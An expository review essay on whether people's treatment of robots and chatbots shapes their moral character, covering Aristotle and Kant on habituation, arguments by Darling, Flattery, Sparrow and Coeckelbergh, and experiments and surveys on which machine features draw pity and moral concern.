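# Which features of robots and AI systems make people's treatment of them shape their moral character

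## What moral habituation means and what would show it

Many people now talk to chatbots or live with robots, and psychologists, philosophers and robot designers ask whether the way people treat these machines affects their character. *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) describes an experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab. Some participants read a short story about a small insect-like toy robot called Frank, who was friendly, easily distracted and fond of the colour red. An experimenter then gave each participant a mallet and told them to strike the robot. People who had read a story about their robot hesitated longer than people who had read nothing. The toy cannot suffer, but it is unclear whether striking it makes a person slightly more ready to hurt a dog or a colleague later, and whether the name and the story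 make any difference to that.

Kate Darling, one of the three researchers, gives an everyday example in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*. A man asked her whether a co-worker who kept abusing the company's internal chatbot was a matter for the personnel department, and she answered that nobody knows. She also asks whether a child who grows up kicking a robot dog would find it easier to kick a real one. The worry resembles Kant's argument about cruelty to animals, and Darling thinks it is a good argument only if enough evidence supports it.

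### Two meanings of habituation

Moral habituation is the shaping of a person's character by repeated conduct, so that kind or cruel acts become easier and more natural. This philosophical use of "habituation", which differs from the psychological one, goes back to Aristotle's *The Nicomachean Ethics*. He writes that people become just by doing just acts and brave by standing their ground in danger, in the same way that they become lyre-players by playing the lyre. He adds that practice makes bad lyre-players as well as good ones. In David Ross's translation, "states of character arise out of like activities".

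Much depends on what counts as "like", since striking a Hexbug toy called Frank may or may not be enough like striking an animal. Aristotle says that a person acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. These are conditions for already having the virtue. Learners acquire that settled character by repeatedly doing what a just person would do, before they can do it as a just person does. So the fact that someone who hits a Hexbug knows it is a toy, and does not knowingly hurt anything, does not by itself rule out an effect on character. Aristotle's text leaves open whether outward resemblance is enough to start with. If it is, a machine that cries out might serve as practice material.

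In psychology, habituation is the weakening of a behavioural response under repeated stimulation, for reasons other than tired senses or muscles. The review *Habituation to pain* attributes this definition to Rankin and colleagues (2009). Desensitisation is the corresponding change in an emotional response, such as guilt or pity. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists it as a standard characteristic of habituation that the response at least partly recovers if the stimulus stops for a while. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it took place. So a person who has stopped feeling pity for squealing robots may feel it again after a month without them, and their pity for people may not have weakened at all.

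Someone who hits a squealing robot every evening feels less pity over time and gets into the habit of hitting, and both changes make it easier to continue. Years on a ward also dull a nurse's distress at the sight of pain, but they make looking after patients second nature. Likewise, a technician who tests robots' pain responses all day may stop flinching without becoming rougher with anyone. Weaker pity is therefore not enough to show that someone's character has become worse. Aristotle offers a more telling sign, the pleasure or pain a person feels in acting. In his view, a man who abstains from an indulgence but resents it is not yet temperate. By that standard, researchers would want to know whether the technician has begun to enjoy the squeals.

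### The causal chain

For a machine's feature to shape how its user treats people, several things have to happen in order:

feature → perceived mind → conduct toward the machine → repetition → changed disposition → conduct toward people

The chain begins with a feature that a designer can add or leave out, such as a face, a voice, a name or a cry. Perceived mind is how much mind people attribute to a thing, regardless of how much it really has. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) reviews studies in which humanlike features raised perceived mind. In one, Stein and colleagues showed 134 people either a text-only chatbot or a humanoid robot with a woman's face. People attributed more mind to the robot, even when the researchers had described its software as simple. This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions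 to something nonhuman.

Perceived mind is hard to measure, though. In another study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, Banks asked 469 people to explain the behaviour of an agent called Ray, which was a person in one version and a social robot or AI in the others. Participants readily explained the humanlike machines' behaviour by mental states, but how much they did so did not correlate with their answers when Banks asked directly whether Ray had a mind. People who give a machine a low score on a questionnaire about mind may therefore still respond to it in a way that guides their conduct.

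People also perceive minds along more than one dimension. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared the characters two at a time on one mental capacity or personal judgement, such as whether a five-year-old girl is more likely to feel pain than a chimpanzee. A factor analysis, which groups capacities whose ratings rise and fall together, sorted the eighteen capacities into two groups. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and agency is the capacity to plan and act, including self-control, memory and thought. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), summarising this work, describes a robot as having moderate agency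 and low experience, a dog as having high experience and low agency, and a typical human as having plenty of both.

The distinction between experience and agency matters for how people treat what they see as having a mind. Gray and colleagues asked which character it would be more painful to harm. Across the thirteen characters, the answers correlated at 0.85 with experience but only 0.26 with agency. Judgments about which character deserved punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. People may therefore be readier to blame a machine that seems clever, and to show mercy to one that seems able to feel pain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that crediting a system with competence does not imply crediting it with feelings or welfare. People see little experience in current machines, though experience is the dimension that matters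 most for harm. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 26 entities, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock on the capacity for pleasure and pain.

These judgements are about harm, but people also help machines. In an experiment by Srinivasan and Takayama, people who saw a robot as acting of its own accord helped it 50% more quickly, so agency may matter more for helping than for harming.

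Repetition gets the least attention, because a laboratory session usually contains only one or a few acts. Yet without repetition, the effect is at most a passing mood. Guingrich and Graziano propose a mechanism for the last links, from repeated conduct to a changed disposition and then to the treatment of other people. People understand each other through schemas, mental models of what a mind is like and how to deal with one. If a machine seems to have a humanlike mind, its user applies the same schema to it, and the behaviour practised on the machine becomes readily available for use with people. On this proposal, transfer should increase with the amount of mind people perceive in the machine, and should not occur when they put the machine in a separate category. Darling gives the example of a *Grand Theft Auto* player who does not try to run anyone over in the car park at work.

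A feature can affect both how often people mistreat a robot and how much each act shapes their character, with opposite results. A cry of pain may discourage people from hitting a robot, so they have fewer cruel acts to learn from. For those who hit it anyway, the cry may make each blow more like hurting a person. Whether robots that cry make their owners crueller or kinder on balance depends on which effect is larger, and counting how often people hit the robot measures only the first.

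### One-step effects, carry-over effects and practice

A one-step effect occurs when a machine's features change how people feel about or treat that machine. The extra seconds of hesitation over Frank are an example. A carry-over effect occurs when contact with a machine changes how people later see or treat other people. If the participants who struck Frank had been ruder to strangers that afternoon, that would have been a carry-over effect. Guingrich and Graziano, who call these "two-step" effects, observe that most research on people and AI measures only one-step outcomes, such as trust and liking. Even a strong one-step effect supports only the early links in the chain from a machine's features to how people treat each other.

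Some carry-over effects might arise because mere exposure to a machine changes how people see each other, regardless of how they treat the machine. Kim and McGill (2023) found that people who had watched a video of a dancing robot were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched a robot move objects. The participants only watched the robot and did not treat it well or badly. Moral habituation, by contrast, requires a person to treat the machine kindly or cruelly, and to do so often.

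In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. The trial is long by the standards of the field, but it randomised only exposure to the chatbot. Participants talked to Replika however they liked, and the outcomes were self-reported. Those who anthropomorphised the chatbot more did report larger effects on their dealings with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). A weaker version of the correlation (0.33) also appeared among the people playing word games, so part of it probably comes from how people fill in questionnaires.

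Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, randomly assigned people to blame ChatGPT, praise it, be angry at it or stay neutral while working on two tasks. The participants then answered an email from a subordinate who had forgotten a critical product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile replies than those who had praised it, so how people treated a machine affected how they treated a person, though an imaginary one. But the experiment took place in one sitting, so a lingering mood would explain the result as well as a change of character would. The paper also reports a difference only between the blame and praise groups, not between either of them and the neutral group, so praise may have reduced hostility as much as blame increased it.

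### The venting hypothesis

A rival view holds that cruelty to machines does people good. Guingrich and Graziano distinguish practice, in which doing something to an AI makes a person do more of it to people, from relief, in which it makes them do less. Luria and colleagues have designed objects to provide relief, including a cushion that vibrates when someone stabs it with a sharp tool and shakes harder with each further stab. They argue that objects give more relief when they react, and they suggest a humanlike bust that shows pain when knives are thrown at it. If they are right, designers should want such objects to show signs of pain.

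The idea comes from catharsis, which Freud and Josef Breuer proposed as a treatment for hysteria. According to *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, the modern hypothesis is that acting aggressively makes people less aggressive afterwards. The paper adds that people could easily be wrong about this, because anger often subsides with time whatever they do, and a player who feels better after a violent game may mistake the better mood for reduced aggression.

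General research on venting gives little support to the idea that it relieves anger. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by about 0.63 of a standard deviation, a sizeable effect. ScienceAlert (2025) reports that the reviewers found little evidence that venting helped, and some cases in which anger rose. Brad Bushman, the senior author, said there was "not a shred of scientific evidence to support catharsis theory".

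That goes a bit far if it means that no physical act can relieve anger. In *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper* (Kanaya and Kawai, 2024), participants received an insulting comment and wrote down their thoughts about it. Throwing the sheet away or shredding it neutralised their anger, but keeping it did not. However, getting rid of a note is very different from stabbing something that shakes, and the study measured anger rather than conduct toward people. Luria's claim that a victim's reaction adds to the relief and the practice hypothesis both need to be tested with machines that react.

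### A study that would settle it

Such a study would randomise both the robot's feature and how participants treat it. Some participants would take home a robot that cries out when handled roughly, and others an otherwise identical silent one. Within each group, participants would be randomly assigned to treat the robot kindly, neutrally or harshly for months. A further group would get no robot. Some weeks after this period ended, observers who did not know the assignments would watch how the participants treated people, for instance how patient they were with a clumsy partner. The delay would give passing moods time to fade and desensitised responses time to recover, so any remaining differences would be more likely to reflect character.

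Write $H$ for the average harshness toward people among those who treated the robot harshly, and $N$ for the average among those who treated it neutrally. The contribution of the cry to moral habituation is then

$$(H_{\text{cry}} - N_{\text{cry}}) - (H_{\text{silent}} - N_{\text{silent}})$$

Each bracket gives the effect of harsh practice with one kind of robot, and the subtraction shows how much the cry adds. Different results would support different accounts:

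| Later conduct toward people | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Harsh users are worse than neutral users, but only if their robot cried | The cry makes harsh treatment train character |
| Harsh users are worse by the same amount with either robot | Practice trains character and the cry is irrelevant |
| All robot users differ from people without a robot, however they treated it | Exposure is at work |
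| Harsh users are better than neutral users | Venting works |
| No group differs from any other | People keep robots and people apart, at least over this period |

Darling remarks that it is hard to trace long-term changes in behaviour to an exact cause, and even this design would have trouble doing so. People who hate shouting at a robot would drop out of the harsh group, and because those who stayed would be less bothered by it, the group would look harsher than the treatment had made it. Assigned cruelty is also a poor substitute for chosen cruelty. Aristotle's virtuous person chooses the act, and a participant who insults a robot because a researcher asked for insults may learn mostly about following instructions. Researchers could instead let people choose how to treat the robot and randomise something that provokes them, such as how often it misunderstands. But months with an irritating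 robot might make people treat each other worse even if they never raised their voice to it.

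## Philosophical arguments that cruelty to machines corrupts people

The worry that cruelty to machines will spread to people is a new form of an old argument about animals. Tobias Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, traces it to Immanuel Kant's *Lectures on Ethics*. Kant held that only beings who can govern themselves by reason have moral status, meaning they matter for their own sake. He granted that animals feel but did not think feeling was enough. In his view, a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work breaks no duty to the dog, but he still does wrong because he damages the humane feeling he owes to other people: "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Philosophers call a duty like this, which concerns the dog but is owed to people, an indirect duty.

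The argument depends on the likeness between animals and people. According to Sparrow (2020) in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, a hurt animal moves and cries much as a hurt person does, so someone who learns to ignore the animal may learn to ignore the person. Kant's own example of a man shooting his dog fits this explanation less well. A single shot is hardly a habit, and the dog may not cry out. The shooting seems callous largely because the dog had served the man, so their relationship matters at least as much as any sign of pain.

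### From Kant's dog to robot companions

Kate Darling applied the argument to social robots, which are robots that interact with people as companions, carers or teachers. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asked whether people's tendency to project emotions onto such robots could justify limited legal protection for them, similar to the laws against animal abuse. She takes Kant's point to be that "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons", and she thinks it extends to robots. Flattery restates the argument in premises and works out what would have to be true for the main one to hold. Written out in full, it goes like this:

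1. Robots that look and act like feeling creatures arouse moral reactions such as pity, even in people who know that the robots feel nothing. *(Empirical)*
2. People who regularly override these reactions weaken them. *(Empirical)*
3. The same reactions hold people back from hurting each other, so people in whom they weaken become likelier to treat others badly. *(Empirical)*
4. People ought to avoid whatever makes them likelier to treat others badly. *(Moral)*
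5. Therefore people ought to avoid regularly treating such robots badly. *(Conclusion)*
6. Society therefore has a reason to protect such robots, by law or by custom. *(Further conclusion, which assumes that laws and customs should discourage wrongs of this kind)*

Flattery takes the moral premise for granted, and most of his evidence concerns the claim that lifelike robots arouse pity even in people who know the robots cannot suffer. In 2015, for instance, the robotics company Boston Dynamics posted a video in which an employee kicks a dog-like robot called Spot, whose legs scramble to keep it upright. Many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although nobody thought Spot could suffer. Their reaction is a one-step effect, like the hesitation over Frank. Flattery says he knows of no study in which treating robots badly caused people to treat each other badly.

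The claim that weaker pity leads to worse conduct is probably the shakiest of the three empirical premises, since experienced nurses, for example, can stop feeling distress and still be gentle. If so, overriding pity for robots would do the most harm to people who have little besides pity to restrain them. Coghlan and colleagues, writing in The Conversation (2019), suspect young children would be most affected because their characters are still forming.

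In *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling told Lalji that in most American states, a case of animal abuse in a home with children triggers a child-abuse investigation. She added that if people brutalised their robots at home, it might be wise to keep an eye on their animals and children. That could be sensible even if cruelty to robots changed nobody, because someone with little empathy might mistreat robots, pets and children alike. Cruelty to a robot would then be a warning sign, but this alone would not justify a legal ban, since preventing the sign would not make the person any less dangerous to pets or children.

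Flattery also considers the objection that the moral premise would forbid far too much. Heavy drinking and stressful jobs such as police work presumably also make people more likely to mistreat others, yet few people would ban either. He replies that protection could be limited to the most lifelike robots, and that with any moral principle, people have to decide how much of it to write into law. Ordinary property law would not be enough, because it allows people to smash their own robots.

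### Flattery's case against building such robots

After defending the argument, Flattery applies it to the design of robots. Kant had to take animals as they were, but people can choose whether to make a robot that whimpers. If a whimpering robot endangers people by giving its owner something to be cruel to, leaving out the whimper would remove the danger more surely than a law protecting the robot, and would avoid a long quarrel about robot rights. Flattery calls the principle of leaving out such features "Minimize Sentient Appearance", sentience being the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. The principle allows exceptions, since a care robot might need some lifelike features to do its work. It also doesn't rule out choosing to treat a Roomba vacuum cleaner as a pet, because Flattery is concerned only with reactions that people cannot help.

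This is stricter than asking for honesty. Margaret Boden and colleagues proposed that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, so that nobody could use an illusion of feeling to exploit vulnerable people. Flattery thinks a see-through panel over the circuits would meet their requirement but not his, because a robot's whimper can arouse pity even in someone looking straight at the circuit board.

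The strength of his reservation depends on what people would mostly do with such robots. If kindness carries over to people as cruelty does, a robot that cries when it falls might give a thousand owners practice in comforting for every one who kicks it. Flattery accepts that lifelike robots might improve some people's characters, but only in special cases where other methods would not work. Sparrow points out that researchers who promote robots for education already assume that dealing with robots shapes people's later behaviour, for instance when they expect children who look after a robot pet to become better at looking after a real one. Anyone who accepts the Kantian argument has to count those possible gains, and neither Kant's lectures nor Flattery's paper explains how to estimate them.

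### Cruelty without a later victim

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks it is unwise to rely on the Kantian argument, because people have disputed for decades whether violent fantasy affects behaviour, and each side mostly scorns the other. He turns instead to virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that asks what sort of person would act in a given way.

Sparrow imagines a man beating a robot dog that cowers and cries, growing angrier until he "kills" it with a baseball bat. He also imagines a man who is courteous to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow expects many people to see something wrong in both cases, even though no robot suffers. He argues that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, so the cruelty is real whether or not anyone else suffers from it.

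The butlers are the more instructive case. Even if they were identical in every feature that suggests pain, the difference in treatment would still look racist because of whom the robots represent. But readers may condemn the man with the bat because they would not want to live next door to him. Their intuition would then rest on a prediction about his behavior, which Sparrow hoped to do without. An act can also reveal a vice without strengthening it. If Sparrow is right, the man who kept abusing his company's chatbot has shown his colleagues something about himself, but the abuse may not have made him any worse.

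Sparrow does not judge kindness to robots the way he judges cruelty to them. He is not inclined to praise someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it gently. He explains this partly by a general difference in how people judge failed attempts. They consider a bungled murder nearly as bad as a successful one, but give a bungled attempt to help much less credit than real help. The rest of his explanation relies on practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is good in life and how to bring it about. Kindness aims at someone's welfare, and a person with practical wisdom knows that a robot has none. Cruelty does not require practical wisdom. In an earlier paper, *The march of the robot dogs*, Sparrow was harsher, calling affection for robot pets a sentimentality that breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately. He now makes an exception for people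 who reasonably mistake a robot for a real animal, and he thinks that wincing when someone kicks a robot dog can express genuine concern for dogs.

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) rejects this asymmetry. He argues that vice requires knowledge too, since nobody can deliberately do harm without knowing what would count as harm. He adds that a person can practise kindness on a robot today in order to be kind to people later, fully aware of what the robot is, much as pilots learn real skills in a flight simulator. He sees no reason why repeating the same actions should fail to form the habit.

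Some of this disagreement is about words. Sparrow denies that practising on a robot is itself kindness, but he does not deny that someone could become kind by doing it. Yet he ends his paper by saying that fantasies of immoral behaviour "can make us vicious" while dreams of virtue cannot make anyone virtuous. His points about practical wisdom do not establish this causal claim.

The flight simulator is a good comparison partly because robots tend to lack the feedback it gives. A simulated plane stalls when the trainee makes a mistake that would stall a real one. A robot dog that wags its tail at every pat doesn't correct mistakes, so a child could learn to be affectionate without learning when a dog wants to be left alone. Kicking takes less skill, so learning it depends less on feedback. If robots can teach cruelty more easily than kindness, this may be why, and designers could reduce the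 difference by building robots that react negatively to clumsy affection.

Sparrow had not tested how widely people share his intuitions. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 146 American adults, who read short stories about people treating robots in ways ranging from very bad to very good. Each participant read four stories at one of ten levels, then rated the person's character and the permissibility of the act. If people condemned cruelty more strongly than they praised kindness, the curve relating the two ratings would have been lopsided. The best-fitting curve was symmetrical. However, its shape is hard to trust because the three questions about permissibility agreed poorly with each other (their reliability was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7). The study also doesn't settle Sparrow's main claim, which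 is about what people should praise rather than what they do praise.

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, argue that robots are tools without rights, but that people should still give social robots a kind of moral consideration because of the relationship users form with them. On their account, people recognise a social robot as a pseudo-person and enter into something close to a social relationship with it, which they do not do with other artefacts. Users then form lasting emotional dispositions and habits before they have thought about them, and these can corrupt their character. The authors consider this corruption bad in itself, even if nobody else suffers. But their argument, like Darling's, depends on a question of fact, in this case whether robots do corrupt their users.

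### Two kicks

Suppose that someone kicks a vending machine that has swallowed their money, and that someone else kicks a robot dog, which whimpers. All of these accounts treat the second kick as worse, for different reasons:

| Account | What matters | Kicking the vending machine | Kicking the robot dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darling and Flattery | Likeness to a suffering creature | Arouses no pity, so there is none to wear down | Overrides pity, which weakens if the kicks continue |
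| Sparrow | What the act represents and whether the person enjoys it | Shows bad temper at most | Shows cruelty if the person enjoys it, even once |
| Coeckelbergh | Repetition and similarity to conduct toward living things | Gives little practice in cruelty | Trains cruelty if repeated, as comforting the dog could train kindness |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | A relationship with a pseudo-person | Involves no such relationship | Probably matters more if the kicker is the owner than if it is a stranger |

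Sparrow's account and the Kantian argument differ when the cases change slightly. An engineer who kicks a robot dog all week to test its balance takes no pleasure in it, so Sparrow has no reason to call the engineer cruel. On the Kantian argument the engineer is still at risk, because repeated kicking can wear down pity whatever its purpose. The accounts also differ if the vending machine whimpers and the robot dog is silent. The silent dog still represents a dog, so enjoying the kick looks as bad to Sparrow as before, while a Kantian has less reason to worry. The vending machine represents nothing in particular, but its whimper might still arouse pity.

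People who kick things whenever they are frustrated, even an ordinary vending machine, are practising losing their temper. They can form this habit whether or not the thing they kick is lifelike or can be harmed. An experiment that measures the added effect of a robot's whimper would have to subtract the effect of kicking itself, which is why the design described earlier includes a silent robot.

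### Suffering and belief

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, object to comparing robots with animals. They grant that people can become attached to both and train both, but argue that animals suffer and robots do not. Flattery replies that Kant thought animals suffer and still denied that anyone has duties to them, so the dog's suffering was never his reason for sparing it. The argument depends on people perceiving something like suffering, which they can also perceive in a robot.

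This answers the objection as far as moral status goes. But Johnson and Verdicchio also say that the comparison is misleading about how the treatment of humanoid robots affects the way people treat each other, and real suffering could make a difference there. A kicked dog may cower or bite the next morning, and its owner has to live with a frightened animal, whereas most robots carry on as if nothing had happened. Perhaps that makes cruelty to robots less serious practice for cruelty to people, but it could also make the cruelty easier to keep up, since the owner never faces the consequences.

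Paula Sweeney, one of the critics Flattery answers, emphasizes what the user believes. People believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but they don't believe this of a robot. Someone who gets used to smashing robots may therefore be forming a habit of smashing things that cannot feel, not of hurting things that can. If she is right, whether a robot whimpers when kicked makes little difference to the character of the person kicking it, except for children and others who might believe it is in pain.

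Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend mainly on what they see and hear, and little on their considered beliefs. The angry viewers of the Spot video support him. But a reaction that doesn't depend on belief may still feed a habit that does. Surgeons presumably flinch less at cutting people open as they gain experience, yet this does not make them readier to use a knife in an argument, because they know what each kind of cutting is for. Flattery has good evidence that people can pity a robot even when they know the truth about it, but much less evidence that this knowledge fails to stop habits formed with robots from carrying over to people.

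A similar gap appears in Flattery's answer to Sparrow, who argued in 2017 that raping a robot can make the rape of women more likely only if the first act represents the second. Flattery suggests that people often have moral reactions to robots without representing any living creature, even unconsciously, and concludes that Sparrow's principle seems false in those cases. But Sparrow's principle was about which acts lead to which other acts, so it could be true even if people pity robots for many different reasons.

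### Only make-believe

*Does Claude Feel The Whip?* (Regev, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, responds to the view that cruelty to machines is only pretence, like shooting characters in a video game. Yaniv Regev, a graduate student at Georgetown University, starts with BadClaude, a program that lets people drag an animated whip across the window of the AI model Claude. Each crack interrupts the model and orders it to work faster, and the program calls it a "clanker", a slur for robots. A day after its release, another programmer released GoodClaude, which praises the model instead. Regev laughed at the whip, then found that it disturbed him because of the people using it, for reasons he takes explicitly from Kant. The question has practical interest because Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned needless and sustained cruelty toward its models that same month, as Harkness (2026) reports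 in *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*.

Regev accepts that research has not shown that violent games make people violent, and he attributes this to players having no relationship with a character who dies and reappears a moment later. He argues that people do have a rapport with AI systems, since they ask them for help with apologies and job interviews, confide in them late at night, and often say please and thank you without being asked. His account implies that kicking a vending machine should not affect a person's character, while kicking a robot dog should affect its owner's character more the longer the owner has lived with it.

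This is hard to reconcile with his broader claim that people are "notoriously bad at compartmentalizing behaviors". If they were that bad at it, games should affect them too, so his argument depends mostly on rapport. His best example of a habit carrying over is a child who learns to swear with friends and then swears at dinner in front of their parents. The child says the same words to people in both settings, which suggests that similarity between the acts also matters. By that measure, typing insults at a chatbot is closer to writing a nasty email than kicking a robot dog is to anything most adults do to each other.

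Flattery answers the comparison with games differently. He expects robots' behaviour to seem more like a feeling creature's than anything on a screen does, because robots have bodies. Coghlan and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot that struggles, staggers, tries to flee and appeals to bystanders might draw out pity or cruelty in a way that a fictional character does not. These replies give little reason to worry about chatbots, which have no bodies, whereas Regev's reply applies to them most of all. Designers who wanted to guard against both dangers would have to consider a robot's movement and cries and a chatbot's memory and intimacy.

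Whether mistreating a machine counts as fiction surely depends in part on whether the person is pretending, which neither reply mentions. An actor who kicks a robot dog on stage is playing someone angry, but an owner who kicks it after a bad day at work is angry, even though the dog's pain is make-believe. Using BadClaude, with its cartoon whip and sound effects, is much closer to the actor's performance, so Regev has chosen one of the cases where the appeal to fiction is most convincing. It is far less convincing for someone who swears in earnest at a customer-service chatbot, because their anger is as real as it would be toward a human agent, and they are dealing with it in the same way.

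## Surveys and rating scales: which features earn a machine moral concern

The Kantian argument applies to machines that seem to suffer, and Regev's applies to machines that people confide in. Surveys can show which features lead people to feel moral concern for a machine, meaning that they think how people treat it matters for the machine's own sake. Surveys of this kind measure concern for the machine rather than changes in character, but they still bear on the Kantian argument, because someone who thinks a machine matters no more than a rock probably has few scruples that hitting it could wear down.

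### Measuring anthropomorphism, perceived mind and concern

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published Godspeed, a standard questionnaire about robots, in 2009. People rate a robot from one to five between pairs of opposites. The questions cover liveliness, likeability, intelligence, safety and anthropomorphism, but not eeriness, which researchers usually measure separately. The anthropomorphism score averages five pairs, including fake–natural, unconscious–conscious and moving rigidly–moving elegantly. This mixes how a robot moves with whether it seems to have a mind, so a graceful robot that seems unconscious can score the same as a clumsy one that seems conscious. The question about movement also makes no sense for a chatbot. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) adapted earlier scales to the chatbot Replika and avoided mixing different qualities by calculating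 separate averages for experience, consciousness, agency and human likeness.

The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) measures how strongly a person tends to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. It asks, for example, to what extent a tree has a mind of its own. People who give trees and the wind high scores may see a mind in any robot, and researchers can use the IDAQ to control for this tendency when they test a feature's effect. But the IDAQ records considered beliefs, so it can miss the many people who talk to their cars as if the cars could understand, but don't believe that cars have minds.

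The ABOT database of robot appearance began as a collection of pictures of 200 real robots with at least one humanlike feature, such as eyes, hands or skin. People rated how humanlike each robot looked, from 0 to 100, so an experimenter can pick two robots that differ by a known amount. The scores leave out movement and voice because people rated only still pictures.

Researchers use mind-perception scales to ask people directly about a machine's mental capacities. Ladak and colleagues, whose survey respondents rated ChatGPT level with a rock, measured experience with two questions, one about pain and one about pleasure, each answered from 0 to 100. Such scales record what people are willing to say about a machine's mind, which can differ from how they explain its behaviour, as Banks found with the agent called Ray.

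Scales of moral concern differ mainly in what they ask about. Ladak and colleagues asked how morally wrong it would be to harm a particular machine and how much moral concern it deserved. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with general statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". General statements like these can miss the concern people have for a particular robot, while answers about harming a robot can reflect concern for its owner.

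### Two robots with four legs

Two robots in the survey by Ladak and colleagues show why human likeness and experience need separate scales. Jennie is a robot puppy that the company Tombot designed as a companion. Spot, the robot from the kicking video, does industrial inspections. The survey did not measure how humanlike the two were, but both would presumably score low because they have four legs and no human face or hands.

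Participants nevertheless gave Jennie the highest experience score of the 14 AI systems in the survey, 16.87 out of 100, which was more than half a standard deviation above Spot's but far below an ant's. On agency, Jennie scored lowest of the 14, more than half a standard deviation below Spot. Jennie also scored slightly higher on experience than Sophia, a humanoid robot with a woman's face. A machine can therefore seem better able to feel without looking more human, perhaps because it looks more like an animal. The survey can't show which feature raised Jennie's experience score, because participants saw a picture of Jennie and also read that it offered emotional support and responded to touch with lifelike movements, facial expressions and sounds.

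Jennie also received the most moral concern of any AI system, 35.92 out of 100, compared with 11.74 for a rock. Across the 14 systems, concern depended more than twice as strongly on perceived experience as on perceived agency. But some of this concern was probably not for the machine's own sake. Participants thought it worse to harm Spot or a self-driving Tesla than a Roomba, although their ratings of how much the three could feel did not differ significantly. They also showed more concern for a river than for any of the AI systems. People who object to harming a river or a car may be thinking of those who drink from it or ride in it, which would make the duty not to harm it an indirect one.

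### Choosing which machine it would be worse to harm

Real robots that express emotion usually also have faces and voices, so comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributes to moral concern. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, separated the features with a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people choose between products whose features vary at random.

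Each of 1,163 Americans saw 13 pairs of imaginary "artificial beings" and, in each pair, chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm. A table described both beings on the same seven of eleven possible features. In one pair, for example, the first being was highly cooperative, made no moral judgements, had a robot-like body and served as a subject of experiments. The second was somewhat cooperative, made some moral judgements, had a humanlike body and provided companionship.

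Because the features varied at random, the effect of each one is a difference between two rates of choice, averaged over all the other features:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{feature present}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{feature absent})$$

Participants would pick a being that expressed emotions "to a great extent" in roughly 61% of its pairings, compared with roughly 39% for one with no emotional expression, an effect of 22.1 percentage points.

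| Feature | Effect of a moderate level (points) | Effect of the highest level (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on moral judgements | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Has a body | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (humanlike) |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
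| Exists for companionship, compared with other purposes | – | 8.2 to 11.5 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Is highly intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | – | 8.4 |

The difference between the top two features is not statistically significant, and neither are the differences among the next three. Intelligence is hard to rank because every being had at least some of it.

Moral judgement ranked first, which is surprising because theories of mind perception tie moral concern mainly to the capacity to feel. The experimenters suggest that people see AI as a threat and grant it concern only if it means well. The result also fits Kant's example of the dog that had served its owner. Trying to avoid damage, the closest item on the list to a sign of pain, had only about half the effect of expressing emotions. This is weak evidence against the importance of pain, because a car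 with automatic brakes also tries to avoid damage, and reading that a machine does so is very different from hearing a whimper.

People may also misjudge which features influence them. When participants in a preliminary study rated 24 features directly, cooperation came first and language fourth. But when people had to choose between beings, language had one of the weaker effects.

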